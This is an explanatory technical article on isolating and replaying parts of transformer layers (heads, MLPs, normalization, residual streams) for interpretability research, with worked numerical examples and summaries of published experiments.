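# Extracting and reusing components of individual transformer layers for analysis

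## What a transformer layer contains and what it means to isolate part of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Almost all such models use the transformer design, a stack of layers that process the text one after another. The layers have similar structures, but each has its own learned weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 12 layers in its small version and 96 in its largest. To learn how a transformer makes its predictions, researchers often work on a single layer or part of one. They copy it out of the network and examine it alone, replace it with something simpler, or run it at another depth or in another model.

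Researchers isolate parts of a model because no one can follow the billions of multiplications behind one predicted word. People might come to understand a model part by part, provided that each part does much the same job from one text to the next and keeps that job when its neighbours change. Experiments have to test whether real models meet this condition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with models of at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. They left out one of the two main kinds of component because they had had much less success in understanding it.

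### From text to next-token scores

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each number is the index of a row in a learned table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and is in the thousands in large models. Some models add a vector to the embedding to encode the token's position in the text, while others encode position in the attention computation of every layer.

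Each position has its own vector, which passes up through the layers. A layer, or block, contains two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, so tokens interact only in attention, as *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) notes. Each sublayer computes an update of the same length *d* as the vector, and the model adds this update to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream.

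An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For position i it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, divides by the square root of the key's length, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one:

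αᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

The head then multiplies the value vectors by these weights and adds them up, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back to length *d*. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The restriction to j ≤ i is called the causal mask. Implementations set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero weight. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it was supposed to predict from its input.

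The MLP is simpler:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector (to 2,048 numbers in the original model). The function σ then acts on each number separately. In the original model, it sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix W₂ maps the result back to length *d*. Each of the 2,048 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron.

Modern models rescale the stream before each sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama 2 uses, drops the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Models normalize the stream once more after the last block. The unembedding matrix then produces a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

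### The block as an addition

Write h for the residual stream as it enters a block, h′ for the stream after attention and h″ for the stream as it leaves. The block then comes down to two equations, an attention update and an MLP update:

h′ = h + Attn(Norm₁(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm₂(h′))

Substituting the first into the second gives the whole block as a function f of its input:

f(h) = h + g(h), where g(h) = Attn(Norm₁(h)) + MLP(Norm₂(h′))

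*An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) presents each stage as an identity plus a residual term, with the idea that each stage changes the representation only mildly. If we write a layer as f(h) = h + g(h), all the weights are in g, and the h term is the residual connection, which carries the input past the sublayers unchanged. Anyone who extracts "a layer" therefore has to decide whether they want f or g.

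Applying the equations to n blocks in turn, with h₀ for the embedding, aₖ for the attention update of block k and mₖ for its MLP update, gives

h_final = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Elhage and colleagues' central observation is that the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and say that components "read" from it and "write" to it.

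A toy model with one block and a stream of two numbers makes the accounting concrete. Let the embedding be (2, 1). Attention adds (1, −1), which makes the stream (3, 0), and the MLP adds (0, 3), which makes it (3, 3). If the unembedding vector for the token "fish" is (1, 2), then the logit for "fish" is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. The same multiplication applied to each term separately gives 4 from the embedding, −1 from attention and 6 from the MLP, which again sum to 9. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits of a full-size model as the same kind of sum, with one term per head and per MLP. (The final normalization, which the toy model lacks, divides the total by a number that depends on every term.)

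The sum is exact, but its terms depend on each other. Removing the attention update in the toy model would change the MLP's input from (3, 0) to (2, 1). The MLP would then generally return something other than (0, 3), so the score would not simply rise from 9 to 10. In a real model, such changes carry through dozens of layers, and the components also share limited space in the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have already contributed to the stream. They saw hints that some neurons and heads perform a kind of memory management by removing from the stream what an earlier layer put there. Describing the function of such a component requires naming the layer whose output it removes.

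Not every model follows the two equations. Some compute both updates from the same input:

f(h) = h + Attn(Norm₁(h)) + MLP(Norm₂(h))

*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) lists Google's PaLM and ViT-22B among the large models that use parallel blocks. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which documents an open 20-billion-parameter language model, gives efficiency as the main reason for using them. In an earlier codebase, they had raised throughput by 15%, with a comparable loss early in training. The model has two separate normalizations because of a coding oversight that its developers noticed too late to restart training. An MLP extracted from a parallel block should receive h as its input rather than h′.

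Hyper-connections, a more recent design, keep several streams side by side, usually four at most. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design but still calls the plain sum the backbone of modern language models. Each sublayer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as its input, and each stream receives its own scaled copy of the update. Several recent large models use a version in which the streams never mix directly. Each stream is then still the embedding plus a sum of updates, but each update has a weight that can vary from token to token. In the general version, the streams also mix at every layer, so a stream is no longer that simple sum.

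### The units, and what each takes as input

Researchers divide the block at five levels. The attention sublayer divides cleanly into heads because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, its output matrix splits into one slice per head, and the sublayer's update is the sum of the heads' outputs. An MLP divides into neurons in the same way. Each neuron multiplies its activation by its own fixed vector, and the MLP's update is the sum of these products, plus a constant bias in models that have one.

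| Unit | What it takes as input | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The stream at the current position and all earlier ones, with mask and position information | The attention and MLP updates together |
| Attention sublayer | The same positions, after normalization | The sum of its heads' updates |
| Attention head | The same as the sublayer | One term of that sum |
| MLP | The normalized vector at one position | One vector at that position |
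| Neuron | The same vector as the MLP | Its activation times a fixed vector |

An MLP is therefore easier to extract than an attention head. It takes one vector of length *d* and returns another, and the rest of the text affects its output only through the input vector. Computing a head's output at position 500 requires the vectors at all 500 positions, the mask, and, in models that encode position inside attention, the position numbers.

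The table omits single coordinates of the residual stream because they have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons do have special standing, since σ acts on each of them separately. That makes a neuron a well-defined unit, though not necessarily a meaningful one. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this property, called polysemanticity, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

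The same survey lists newer variants in which these boundaries are less clear. In Llama 3, groups of heads share key and value matrices, so a copy of one head has to include matrices that other heads also use. In most layers, DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, so a copy of an expert without the router lacks the rule for when that expert applies.

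### Three senses of isolation

When researchers speak of isolating a component they can mean quite different things, and the results support different conclusions.

The mildest way to isolate a component is to leave it in place and record its activity. A hook, a piece of code attached to a module of the running model, stores the module's inputs and outputs. Over many texts, these records show when a neuron is active, how large a head's updates are, and what information someone could decode from the recorded values. They do not show that the model uses that information. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to detect some property in a model's activations, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe is evidence only of correlation.

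Isolating a component can also mean copying it and running the copy alone on recorded inputs, a procedure known as replay. If the copy's outputs match the recorded ones, the researcher has captured everything the component depends on. The researcher can then edit the inputs, for example by deleting one earlier position from a head's input, and see how the update changes without running the other 95 layers. Replay doesn't show how the update would have affected later layers, and an input edited by hand may be one that the full model never produces.

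The third sense is to run the component somewhere it was never trained to run: at another depth, alongside a layer it used to follow, or in a different network. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which blocks trained to run in sequence are run in parallel. Normalization was one of the difficulties, since each block's normalization had been trained on a particular distribution of inputs. Success in such a test shows that the component still works on a changed input and that whatever comes next can still use its update. Failure is harder to interpret, because the component may be computing the same function as before on vectors unlike any in its training.

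### Basic measures and interventions

All three kinds of work need a way to say how much a change matters. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives the text, normalized by the number of tokens n:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. A model that gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gives the text a probability of 1/64 and has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexities can be safely compared only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, which matters when moving a component from one model to another.

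Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A damaged model could leave that number intact and scramble all the others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution P of the original model with the distribution Q of the altered one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are identical. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.14. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.13, so the order has to be stated.

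Ablation and patching provide causal evidence, which recording alone does not. Ablation removes a component's update, or replaces it with a fixed or average value, to measure how the output changes. Setting the update to zero is simplest, but it can put the stream in a state that no real text produces, and part of the damage then comes from giving later layers unfamiliar input. An average over many texts is usually less disruptive. Patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, the model reads "Rome is in" and predicts "Italy". When they insert the output that one MLP produced on "Paris is in", the prediction changes to "France", which suggests that this output carried the information that distinguishes the two cities.

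After either intervention, the later components compute their updates from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes the resulting changes in their outputs. Sometimes those changes compensate for the damage, which is called self-repair. Early studies found that removing a large share of a model's attention heads need not hurt its performance much. A small effect from ablation can therefore mean either that the component did little or that others compensated for its removal.

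## Separating a component from the residual connection and the normalization

Anyone who isolates part of a layer has to choose between the whole block, f(h) = h + g(h), and its update, g, and decide whether to copy the normalization in front of a sublayer. In most model code, a hook on a whole block records the residual stream after the update has been added, while a hook on an attention or MLP module records an already normalized vector as input and an update as output.

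Suppose the residual stream enters a layer as (10, 2) and the layer's update is (−0.5, 1), so the stream leaves as (9.5, 3). The table shows the result of each cut. Its last row assumes that the update comes from one sublayer behind an RMSNorm with no learned scale.

| Part copied | Input | Output | How to put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with its residual connection | (10, 2) | (9.5, 3) | Replace the stream with the output |
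| Update alone, normalization included | (10, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | Add the output to the stream |
| Sublayer without its normalization | (1.39, 0.28) | (−0.5, 1) | Normalize the stream first, then add the output to it |

Suppose the stream is (10, 2) and the update is (−0.5, 1). Adding the whole block's output to the stream gives (19.5, 5), which counts the input twice. Replacing the stream with the update alone discards what every earlier layer added. Feeding the stream to a sublayer without its normalization makes the input 7.2 times too long. None of these mistakes stops the program, because all the vectors have the same number of entries.

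Including the normalization also makes the copy's output independent of the length of its input vector. RMSNorm maps (10, 2) and (100, 20) to the same vector, so the sublayer returns (−0.5, 1) for both. Adding that update rotates the shorter vector by about 6 degrees and the longer one by about 0.6. A component can therefore compute the same update at two depths but have a tenth of the effect at one of them.

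### Why successive states look alike

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, the layer's update raises the stream's second coordinate from 2 to 3, so a later neuron that reads only that coordinate would receive a 50% larger input. The layer's input and output still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, which alone would suggest that the layer does almost nothing. The similarity between the input and the update is −0.26, so most of the update is perpendicular to the input.

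*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares updates with the stream in this way to interpret what layers do. A similarity of zero means the layer writes a new feature to the stream, a negative value means it erases features, and a positive value means it strengthens existing ones. By that reading, the layer in the example mostly writes something new. The part of its update that lies along the input is (−0.29, −0.06), which shortens the existing vector by about 3%.

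Addition makes successive states similar by default. If a stream is the sum of k perpendicular updates of equal length, its cosine similarity with the stream one update later is √(k/(k + 1)). For k = 50 that is 0.990, even though the updates are unrelated. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) makes a similar calculation for whole networks, using an index that roughly counts the distinct states in a stack of L layers. For unrelated updates the index equals 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however deep the network is. Among the paper's sixteen models, those with at least 7 billion parameters have an index between 1.15 and 2.30, despite depths of 32 to 64 layers. Adding unrelated updates would by itself produce values of about this size, so they are not direct evidence that a model underuses its layers.

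An earlier and much-noticed result needs the same caution. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested whether a single matrix could reproduce what a layer does to the stream. They collected the vectors entering a layer as the rows of X and the vectors leaving it as the rows of Y. They then centred both sets, scaled each to a total length of one, and computed

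linearity score = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A linearity score of 1 means that some matrix A maps a layer's inputs exactly to its outputs. Decoder models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM scored near 0.99. Subtracting each layer's input from its output, which leaves only the update, lowered the score significantly, partly because each block's update is very small in norm compared with the residual stream.

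A layer can have a linearity score of 0.99 even if its entire computation is non-linear. If every update is a tenth as long as the residual stream and no matrix can predict any part of it, the unexplained share of the output is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. The linearity score for the output is then 0.99, while the score for the update alone is zero.

The score still has some practical value, since Razzhigaev and colleagues could remove or linearly approximate a few of the most linear layers with little loss in performance. But they also trained small models with a penalty that pulled successive states closer together, which lowered the linearity score at every layer. The average result of their 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model made up for the enforced similarity with more non-linear processing. The paper also uses "main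 stream" for vectors without the residual part in one section and for vectors with it in the next, so it is hard to tell which kind became less linear during pretraining.

Measuring before or after the residual addition also affects estimates of how much information a layer keeps. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy that describes how evenly a text's token vectors spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is low when a few directions dominate. In the decoder models it studies, this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. When measured after each operation within a layer, the attention and MLP outputs often showed only a mild drop in entropy, and the marked drop appeared once the model had added them to the residual stream.

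Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as the residual connection filtering information, but addition alone can produce such a drop. Suppose the stream has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and an uncorrelated update has a variance of 1 along each. Measured in order, entropy falls from 0.69 for the update to 0.10 after the addition. But the stream's entropy was 0.06 before the addition, so the update raised it slightly.

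Leaving out the residual connection can be just as misleading. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a token's vector after attention comes from other tokens in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. The estimate was 97% using attention weights alone, 85% after accounting for the lengths of the vectors that attention moves, 22% with the residual connection included, and 19% with normalization included as well. The attention update comes mostly from other positions, but it is small compared with the vector the model adds it to. The update is therefore the better thing to study when the question is what a layer computes, and the resulting state is better when the question is what later layers receive.

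### How normalization ties a component to every earlier update

Subtracting the residual part isolates a component's output. Its input still depends on all the earlier components, and normalization makes that dependence harder to untangle. RMSNorm computes

Norm(h) = γ ⊙ h / s(h), where s(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Here γ is a learned vector of scales, one per coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If h is the sum of two updates u and v, the result is γ ⊙ u/s(h) + γ ⊙ v/s(h). Each update has its own term, but the divisor s(h) in both terms depends on u and v together.

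If u = (3, 0), v = (0, 4) and all the learned scales are 1, the sum u + v is (3, 4) and its root mean square is 3.54, so u contributes 3/3.54 = 0.85 to the first coordinate of the normalized vector. Removing v leaves u unchanged but lowers the root mean square to 2.12, so the contribution of u rises to 3/2.12 = 1.41. A component that reads only the first coordinate would therefore respond to the removal of v, even though v is zero in that coordinate.

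In a deep model, removing a single update usually changes the normalization divisor only slightly. If a stream is the sum of a hundred perpendicular updates of equal length, removing one reduces the divisor by 0.5%. But some updates are far longer than the rest. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token of a text grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in a single attention layer. Removing that update would raise the normalized contribution of every other update at that position roughly sevenfold.

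### Folding the learned scale into the next weights

Part of the normalization can go without any approximation. The vector that leaves it always passes straight into a weight matrix W, and multiplying the coordinates by γ before applying W is the same as multiplying the columns of W by γ in advance:

W(γ ⊙ ĥ) = (W diag(γ)) ĥ, where ĥ = h/s(h)

The same step absorbs the offset β that LayerNorm adds, because W(γ ⊙ ĥ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) ĥ + (Wβ + b). Subtracting the mean is also linear, so it can be folded into a matrix too. This leaves only the division by s, which is one number per token.

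As a numerical check, suppose γ = (2, 0.5), a neuron has input weights (1, 4), and the divided vector is (0.85, 1.13). The original model scales this vector to (1.70, 0.565), and the neuron computes 1.70 + 4 × 0.565 = 3.96. The folded weights are (2, 2), and 2 × 0.85 + 2 × 1.13 gives the same result. In an attention sublayer, γ must be folded into the query, key and value matrices of every head. Folding lets us compare one component's input weights directly with another's output vectors, because the weights already include the scale. But if a folded MLP is placed after a normalization that still has its γ, the scale is applied twice.

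Folded and unfolded models are algebraically equivalent, but rounding can make their outputs differ. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a fold that at first seemed to change a model's outputs substantially, because the two versions rounded differently in BF16, a 16-bit number format. After the researchers repeated the fold in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the outputs in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was 0.00007, and both versions always ranked the same token first.

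### Holding the scale at its recorded value

Once a model has processed a text, s is a known number for each token. Researchers often treat it as a constant from then on, which they call freezing the normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues give the resulting split for LayerNorm. If the input y is a sum of vectors yⱼ, then

LayerNorm(y) = Σⱼ γ ⊙ (yⱼ − mean(yⱼ)) / s(y) + β

where s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete sum. No approximation is involved as long as s keeps the value it had in that run. In the example with u = (3, 0) and v = (0, 4), the frozen contributions are 0.85 and 1.13, which together make up the whole normalized vector.

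The frozen split can poorly predict the effect of removing an update. If an output score is the sum of the two normalized coordinates, 0.85 + 1.13 = 1.98, the frozen calculation predicts that removing v will lower the score by 1.13. The score actually falls by only 0.57, to 1.41, because the contribution of u grows.

Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they computed the direct logit attribution, which is the head's contribution to the score of the correct next token with the normalization scale frozen. They compared it with the change in score after subtracting the head's update from the final residual stream and normalizing again. The average difference was 49% of the average size of that change, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

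An error of that size matters when a researcher uses frozen contributions to predict the result of an ablation. The contributions are still exact as an account of how the score arose in one particular run. In an ablation or patching experiment, the normalization should normally recompute its scale, as it would in the real model. Freezing the scale is useful for separating the part of an effect that comes from the change in scale from the rest.

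### Training the normalization away

A frozen scale is valid only for the run that produced it. Baroni and colleagues went further and trained GPT-2 models to work with a single constant scale for all tokens. In place of LayerNorm they used

γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the stream at that point in the network. This is a linear map plus a constant, so all of it folds into the next weights.

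Replacing every normalization at once damaged the models beyond repair. The researchers therefore removed the normalizations one by one while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They first removed those before the MLPs, from the bottom layer upwards, then those before attention, treating the query-key and value paths separately, and finally the one before the unembedding. The loss usually jumped after a removal, and they trained the model for a number of steps before the next one. They also penalized differences between the tokens' standard deviations so that one constant could replace them. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

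Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers a model's loss on similar text even when LayerNorm is kept, so the researchers trained control models with LayerNorm for the same number of steps. The table gives the average loss per token on held-out OpenWebText.

| Model | Steps | Original | Control with LayerNorm | LayerNorm removed | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
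| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing the normalization from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) raises the loss by about 0.03, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 11.9 to 12.2. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

Removing LayerNorm causes a serious failure on rare inputs that the average loss does not reveal. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a very small number of sequences accounted for the difference. Without sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters, the gap shrank to 0.03 again. Anyone who uses these models for analysis should check that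 their texts resemble the fine-tuning data.

Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. In GPT-2 Small, the discrepancy with the true direct effect fell from 49% to zero, because the last step before the logits became linear. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many patching experiments at once. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's error, but other non-linear parts of the network probably cause it.

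Removal also changed the models in ways that limit their use for studying the originals. The long vector at the first token disappeared. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% in the original model to 45%. The models also became overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's next-token distributions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

Part of the overconfidence comes from a few neurons in the last MLP that help regulate the model's confidence. These neurons have large output weights, but they directly raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. They act mainly by lengthening the residual stream vector, which makes the final normalization shrink the other components' contributions to the logits. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest such neurons with its average raised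 the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. A researcher who isolated one of these neurons without the final normalization would conclude that it did nothing.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* repeats the LayerNorm removal on a model of GPT-2 scale with a different attention function. The researchers replaced all 25 normalizations over 3,400 training steps, trained for another 1,600, and ended with a loss 0.009 higher than before. A model they trained from scratch with a substitute for LayerNorm had a loss 0.11 higher than that of the model whose LayerNorm they had removed. Both sets of experiments used models that are small by current standards. For larger models, researchers who need the normalization to be linear mostly freeze it.

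### Normalized outputs and second inputs

The cuts described so far assume that a component normalizes its input and adds its raw output to the stream. Some models normalize the output as well:

h′ = h + Norm₂(Attn(Norm₁(h)))

The update is now the output of Norm₂, so a copy of the sublayer has to include it. Norm₂ also makes it harder to separate the heads' contributions. Their outputs still add up inside the sublayer, but Norm₂ divides the sum by a number that depends on all of them. If two heads produce (3, 0) and (0, 4), removing the second raises the first head's contribution to the stream from 0.85 to 1.41.

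BERT normalizes after the addition, h′ = Norm(h + Attn(h)), so each sublayer rescales the embedding and all earlier updates. The final vector is therefore not a plain sum of the embedding and the updates, and subtracting h from h′ does not give Attn(h).

Another design gives attention an input that does not come from the current stream at all. In an ordinary model, layer n computes its value vectors from the stream that enters it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, mix in the values from the first layer:

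Vₙ = λ₁V₁ + λ₂HₙWₙ

Hₙ is the residual stream entering layer n at all positions, Wₙ is that layer's value matrix, and λ₁ and λ₂ are two fixed or learned numbers. The model reached the same validation loss as a standard transformer with 16% fewer parameters. To replay the attention sublayer of layer 20 in such a model, a researcher has to record V₁, the first layer's values, as well as the stream. Ablation also changes, because removing the first layer's update from the stream leaves V₁ intact, and the first layer still affects every later one through it.

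In one eight-layer version, layers 6 to 8 had no value matrices and used V₁ alone. This version had a validation loss of 2.696, against 2.739 for the standard model. In those layers, the residual stream determines only which positions attention draws on, while the content that attention moves comes from the first layer.

### Several parallel streams

In the version of hyper-connections that Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) present in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the parallel streams mix at every sublayer. Write X for the array of n streams, each of length *d*. One step is then

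X′ = RX + wᵀ g(pX)

The sublayer g takes as input a mixture of the streams, weighted by the n numbers in p. The n numbers in w scale each stream's copy of the update, and the matrix R mixes the streams with one another. The model computes p, w and R partly from learned constants and partly from the current contents of the streams.

The sublayer is as easy to copy as before, since it still takes one vector and returns one, but the difference between the streams before and after the step no longer equals the sublayer's update. For example, if the two streams are (4, 0) and (0, 2), and R replaces a quarter of each stream with a quarter of the other, mixing gives (3, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). With p = (0.5, 0.5), the sublayer receives (2, 1). If it returns (1, −1) and w = (1, 0.5), the streams end as (4, −0.5) and (1.5, 1). The first stream has changed by (0, −0.5), although the sublayer added (1, −1)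 to it.

Xie and colleagues restrict R to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, so mixing cannot change the total of all the streams. In the example, the total goes from (4, 2) to (5.5, 0.5), a change of (1.5, −1.5), which is the sublayer's update times the sum of the numbers in w. The total therefore still behaves like an ordinary residual stream with weighted updates, but the next component does not receive this total because it applies its own p.

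R is restricted to keep training stable. In a 27-billion-parameter model without the restriction, the combined mixing of many layers amplified signals by factors of up to 3,000. Removing the mixing entirely would lose most of the benefit, because R alone accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement in loss in a comparison of the three ingredients.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) documents a large model that uses several residual streams, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, mentions a four-stream version in GLM-5.3-Flash. Most tools for analysing transformers assume a single stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to find out how to adapt these tools. They first ran the model normally and recorded its mixing weights. They then set two streams to zero at some layer, held the mixing weights at their recorded values,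 and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. Finally, they restored one of the two streams to see how much of the damage this repaired. Holding the weights fixed serves the same purpose as freezing a normalization, since the model would otherwise compute new weights from the damaged streams.

With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%. The streams could differ in this way even when they were very similar by a standard measure of representations, so comparing states is misleading here too. The model was weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Larger models may distribute computation across streams differently.

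### Attention over earlier outputs

Attention residuals do away with the running sum. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each sublayer form its own weighted average of everything that earlier sublayers have produced:

hₗ = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ is the output of sublayer i alone. To compute the weights for sublayer l, the model takes the dot product of the sublayer's learned vector, called its pseudo-query, with each normalized output and applies a softmax, so the weights sum to one. The weights differ between tokens because they depend on these outputs. Any learned scale in the normalization can be folded into the pseudo-query, just as γ can be folded into a weight matrix.

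With attention residuals, a component can't be extracted together with its residual connection, because no input travels past the sublayer. There is also no single stream at a given depth, because each sublayer applies its own weights to the earlier outputs. In the earlier toy model, the embedding, attention output and MLP output were (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 3), and any later component would have received their sum, (3, 3). With attention residuals, a sublayer that weights them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 receives (1.2, 1.2), and one that weights them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 receives (0.3, 2.4). Running an extracted component therefore requires either its recorded input or both its pseudo-query and all the earlier outputs.

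Ablation also becomes ambiguous. If a researcher removes the MLP output and keeps the other weights at 0.5 and 0.2, the first of these sublayers receives an input of (1.2, 0.3). If the researcher instead drops the MLP from the softmax, the remaining weights rise to 0.71 and 0.29, and the input becomes (1.71, 0.43). Setting the MLP output to zero before the softmax gives a third result, because the softmax still assigns some weight to a vector of zeros.

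Storing every output takes a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts two outputs per transformer block, so the last sublayer of a 93-block model would draw on 186 separate vectors, including the embedding. The Kimi Team's practical version divides the network into about eight groups of consecutive layers. Within a group, the outputs add up as usual. Each sublayer then takes a weighted average over the embedding, the totals of the finished groups and the partial total of its own group, so it cannot weight two components of an earlier group separately. In the published code, the partial total resets at each group boundary, so a hook that treats it as the residual stream would miss everything from earlier groups.

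Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, already uses this design, which Kimi (2026) names as one of the model's two architectural updates. According to Raschka, it adds about 4% to the cost of training the model and 2% to the cost of running it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with attention residuals, in which each group spans four transformer blocks.

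*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo and Cai, 2026) compared averaging the accumulated states at earlier depths with averaging the updates in such a mechanism. The states were so alike that in deeper layers the weights were close to uniform, with the largest around 0.2. Switching to updates improved perplexity by 1.7% to 8.2% in models of 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. The Kimi Team's equations already use each sublayer's output alone, although Luo and Cai present this as a correction to the original method. Their experiment is better evidence that, in general, a model that has to choose among earlier layers does better when it is given each layer's update instead of the accumulated state.

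## Copying a component out of a running model and checking the copy

After deciding where to cut, a researcher has to collect the component's weights, its settings, and every input it received in the running model. Mistakes at this stage usually produce numbers of the right size and shape, so the copy needs two tests. The first replays the recorded inputs through the copy, and the second puts the copy back into the model and compares predictions.

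An MLP from GPT-2 small makes a convenient example. It takes a vector of 768 numbers, expands it to 3,072 and maps it back to 768. Its two matrices and two bias vectors contain

768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 3,072 × 768 + 768 = 4,722,432

parameters, about 19 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The model's twelve MLPs together hold 46% of its 124 million parameters.

### Recording the inputs

PyTorch, the framework that runs most open models, arranges a model as a tree of named modules. In Hugging Face's *transformers* library, which has standard code for most of these models, the MLP in GPT-2's sixth block is `transformer.h[5].mlp`, since the count starts at zero. In a Llama model, the same part is `model.layers[5].mlp`.

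In PyTorch, a pre-hook runs just before a module and receives its inputs, while a forward hook runs just afterwards and receives its output. Either can also return a replacement value. For a ten-token text, a pre-hook on the example MLP records ten normalized vectors of 768 numbers, and a forward hook records the ten updates the MLP outputs.

A hook receives a reference to the live array, so it should save a copy. Otherwise, if later code changes the array in place, the recorded values change too. By default, PyTorch gives a pre-hook only the positional arguments. Llama's blocks pass everything to attention as keyword arguments, so a default pre-hook there records nothing. Setting `with_kwargs=True` includes the keyword arguments.

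### Copying the weights and settings

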